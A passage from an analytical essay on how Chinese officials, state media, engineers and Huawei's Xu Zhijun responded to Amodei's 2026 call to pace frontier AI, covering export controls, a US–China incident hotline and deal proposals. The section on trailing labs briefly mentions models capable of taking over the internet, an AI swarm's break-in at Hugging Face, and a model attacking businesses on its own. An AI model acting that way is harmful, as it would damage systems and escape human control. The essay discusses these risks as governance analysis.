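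In the foreign ministry's short first reply, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事) and stirring up confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to the text Xinhua carried. The English versions in Global Times and the Associated Press use "fear-mongering", which makes it sound as though Guo was dismissing the dangers of AI. Judging by the Chinese wording, he was more likely objecting to the Reuters question, which had quoted Amodei on the danger of a Chinese lead. He did not say whether labs should slow down.

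Guo gave a milder answer the next day, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 published in full in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). He said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control (失控). Xi Jinping had used the same word in Shanghai in July. Guo also cited a new version of China's AI safety governance framework, published the day before, which updates the official list of risks and recommends responses. He did not mention biological weapons, which Bloomberg had specifically asked about.

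In the same answer, Guo said that a few countries or companies could not produce a workable solution by themselves and that the United Nations should be the main channel. That is an objection to Amodei's plan, in which democracies agree first and then approach China. His position leaves room for a coordinated slowdown, though he did not offer one.

Global Times was much harsher than the diplomats. Over the following week, it quoted one expert after another who saw the call as an attempt to contain China. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The newspaper is part of the Party's press and chooses whom it interviews, so the agreement among its experts is poor evidence of what Chinese specialists in general think.

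Some Chinese experts still favoured coordination. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute in Beijing, said that no country could handle AI alone and that the major economies in particular had to work together. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thought that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations, but warned that the long-term risks deserve serious attention. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. All three wanted more governance, but these reports don't show any of them calling for slower development.

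### A DeepSeek engineer and a Huawei chairman

None of the people quoted so far leads DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or Alibaba, and neither the ministries nor Global Times speak for those who do. In the same weeks, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, and ten days after the essay Eddie Wu announced Alibaba's plans for far larger models. Both projects must have been under way long before, so they are not replies to Amodei, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

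Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, gave the sharpest response from inside one of the companies. On 13 September he wrote on his personal blog that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He believed a few companies would keep the best AI for a small minority, and said he stayed at DeepSeek because it gives its models away.

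Liu treats an American lab's success as a danger to the world, something the four companies' leaders have rarely if ever done in public. But he fears a company and its closed models, and he distrusts OpenAI too. The race he describes also has little to do with countries. He says that AI will soon write his kind of code as well as he does, and that other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped working, so he has to join the arms race.

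Irene Zhang reports that by 18 September DeepSeek had neither supported Liu nor asked him to remove the post. Readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly agreed with him, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". American and British visitors to the labs that spring had met hardly any such hostility. Neither commenters on a viral post nor polite hosts are a representative sample of engineers, but Zhang follows these communities closely and thinks the mood has changed. She attributes the anger to the discovery that some Americans really see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

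Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, answered the slowdown call more calmly. *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), an 8 October report by the Chinese technology site 快科技, paraphrases him as saying that people in China probably feel the risks of AI much less strongly than people in the American industry do. He argued that Chinese developers' first task is to catch up faster, because only a developer with good enough technology can really perceive the dangers at the frontier. Once they catch up, he said, they will naturally reach the same judgement as the Americans. Xu also said that the industry had to balance development against control of the risks.

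Xu gives catching up as a reason not to slow down, and does so more plainly than Liang, Tang Jie or Wu has on record. He accepts that the Americans may be right about their own models, and does not call them insincere or accuse them of containment. But he has a commercial interest in the question, because Huawei sells chips to the labs that are trying to catch up, and they already want more than it can make.

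Gao Wen, a senior Chinese computer scientist, likewise said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount".

### Does trailing make a lab safer?

Xu is right about one kind of danger. The lab with the most capable model meets new problems first, and the labs behind it can learn from what happens. Chinese labs read about the Hugging Face break-in before they had a swarm that could do the same. If Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is correct, and Chinese labs trail by six to eight months, they would have a model capable of taking over the internet between September 2027 and May 2028. The delay would help them if they used it to prepare.

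The risk of misuse, by contrast, depends on what a model can do and who can get it, regardless of whether its developer is behind. When Kimi K3 came out, it trailed Anthropic's best model, but anyone can download it, and government testers judged that it could attack poorly defended businesses by itself.

The gap also appears small in evidence that Chinese state media like to cite. Qi quotes the bank JPMorgan's assessment that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to the American frontier while remaining free to download. The Stanford AI Index put the overall performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent. Global Times used these figures to show that American companies are nervous. The figures also make it hard to argue that Chinese models are too weak to worry about, although benchmark averages can hide large gaps in particular skills, such as hacking.

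Xu's explanation of why Chinese developers feel less risk has another weakness. A lab learns of a danger by testing for it, and the Chinese companies have published very little testing of dangerous abilities. American government testers and Beijing's Fangcun AI found problems in models that Zhipu and DeepSeek had already released. Chinese developers may feel less risk partly because they test for it less, and catching up would not change that.

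It is also unclear when Chinese labs would have caught up. As long as American labs keep improving, Chinese labs can say they are still behind. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would catch up sooner and, by Xu's account, would then see the danger for themselves and want to be careful too.

Amodei wants to keep Chinese labs from drawing level because he thinks one that does may then pull ahead. But if Xu is right about how developers come to feel risk, chip controls also prolong the period in which Chinese labs feel excused from slowing down, because they keep those labs behind for longer. Better testing would be a quicker way to convince them of the risk, since a lab can test the model it already has.

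### The talks with China and Amodei's November proposals

Xu thought China was too far behind to slow down, and American politicians also cited competition between the two countries when they rejected the slowdown. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump said that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also said that only China was pleased by what he called a sick conspiracy against AI and data centres. Two days later, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

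The two governments nonetheless kept talking. Trump and Xi had planned to discuss AI at their meeting in late September, and after Xi's state visit the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed this in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline lets one government warn the other about an accident, but it does not limit what any lab may build. It would also depend on labs promptly telling their own governments when something goes wrong, as labs in China are already expected to do under its rules for frontier AI. Further talks followed in November.

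In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside the labs. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely, and would pace progress at the frontier more generally. He still opposed a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

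His proposals would put no direct obligation on DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or Alibaba, but he still asked for export controls, the request that affects them most. The third of the three steps he listed in September was an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November he described that step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", combining two requests that Chinese critics found contradictory.

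In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that American rules can do enough by themselves. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would have it resume development and try to slow China down only if negotiations failed.

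Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of trade restrictions to win a deal that binds both sides. The threat works only if Washington is willing to forgo the restrictions in return for an agreement. Amodei would keep the export controls during the talks, so Chinese labs would gain little from slowing down except safety, which by Xu's account they do not yet feel much need for.
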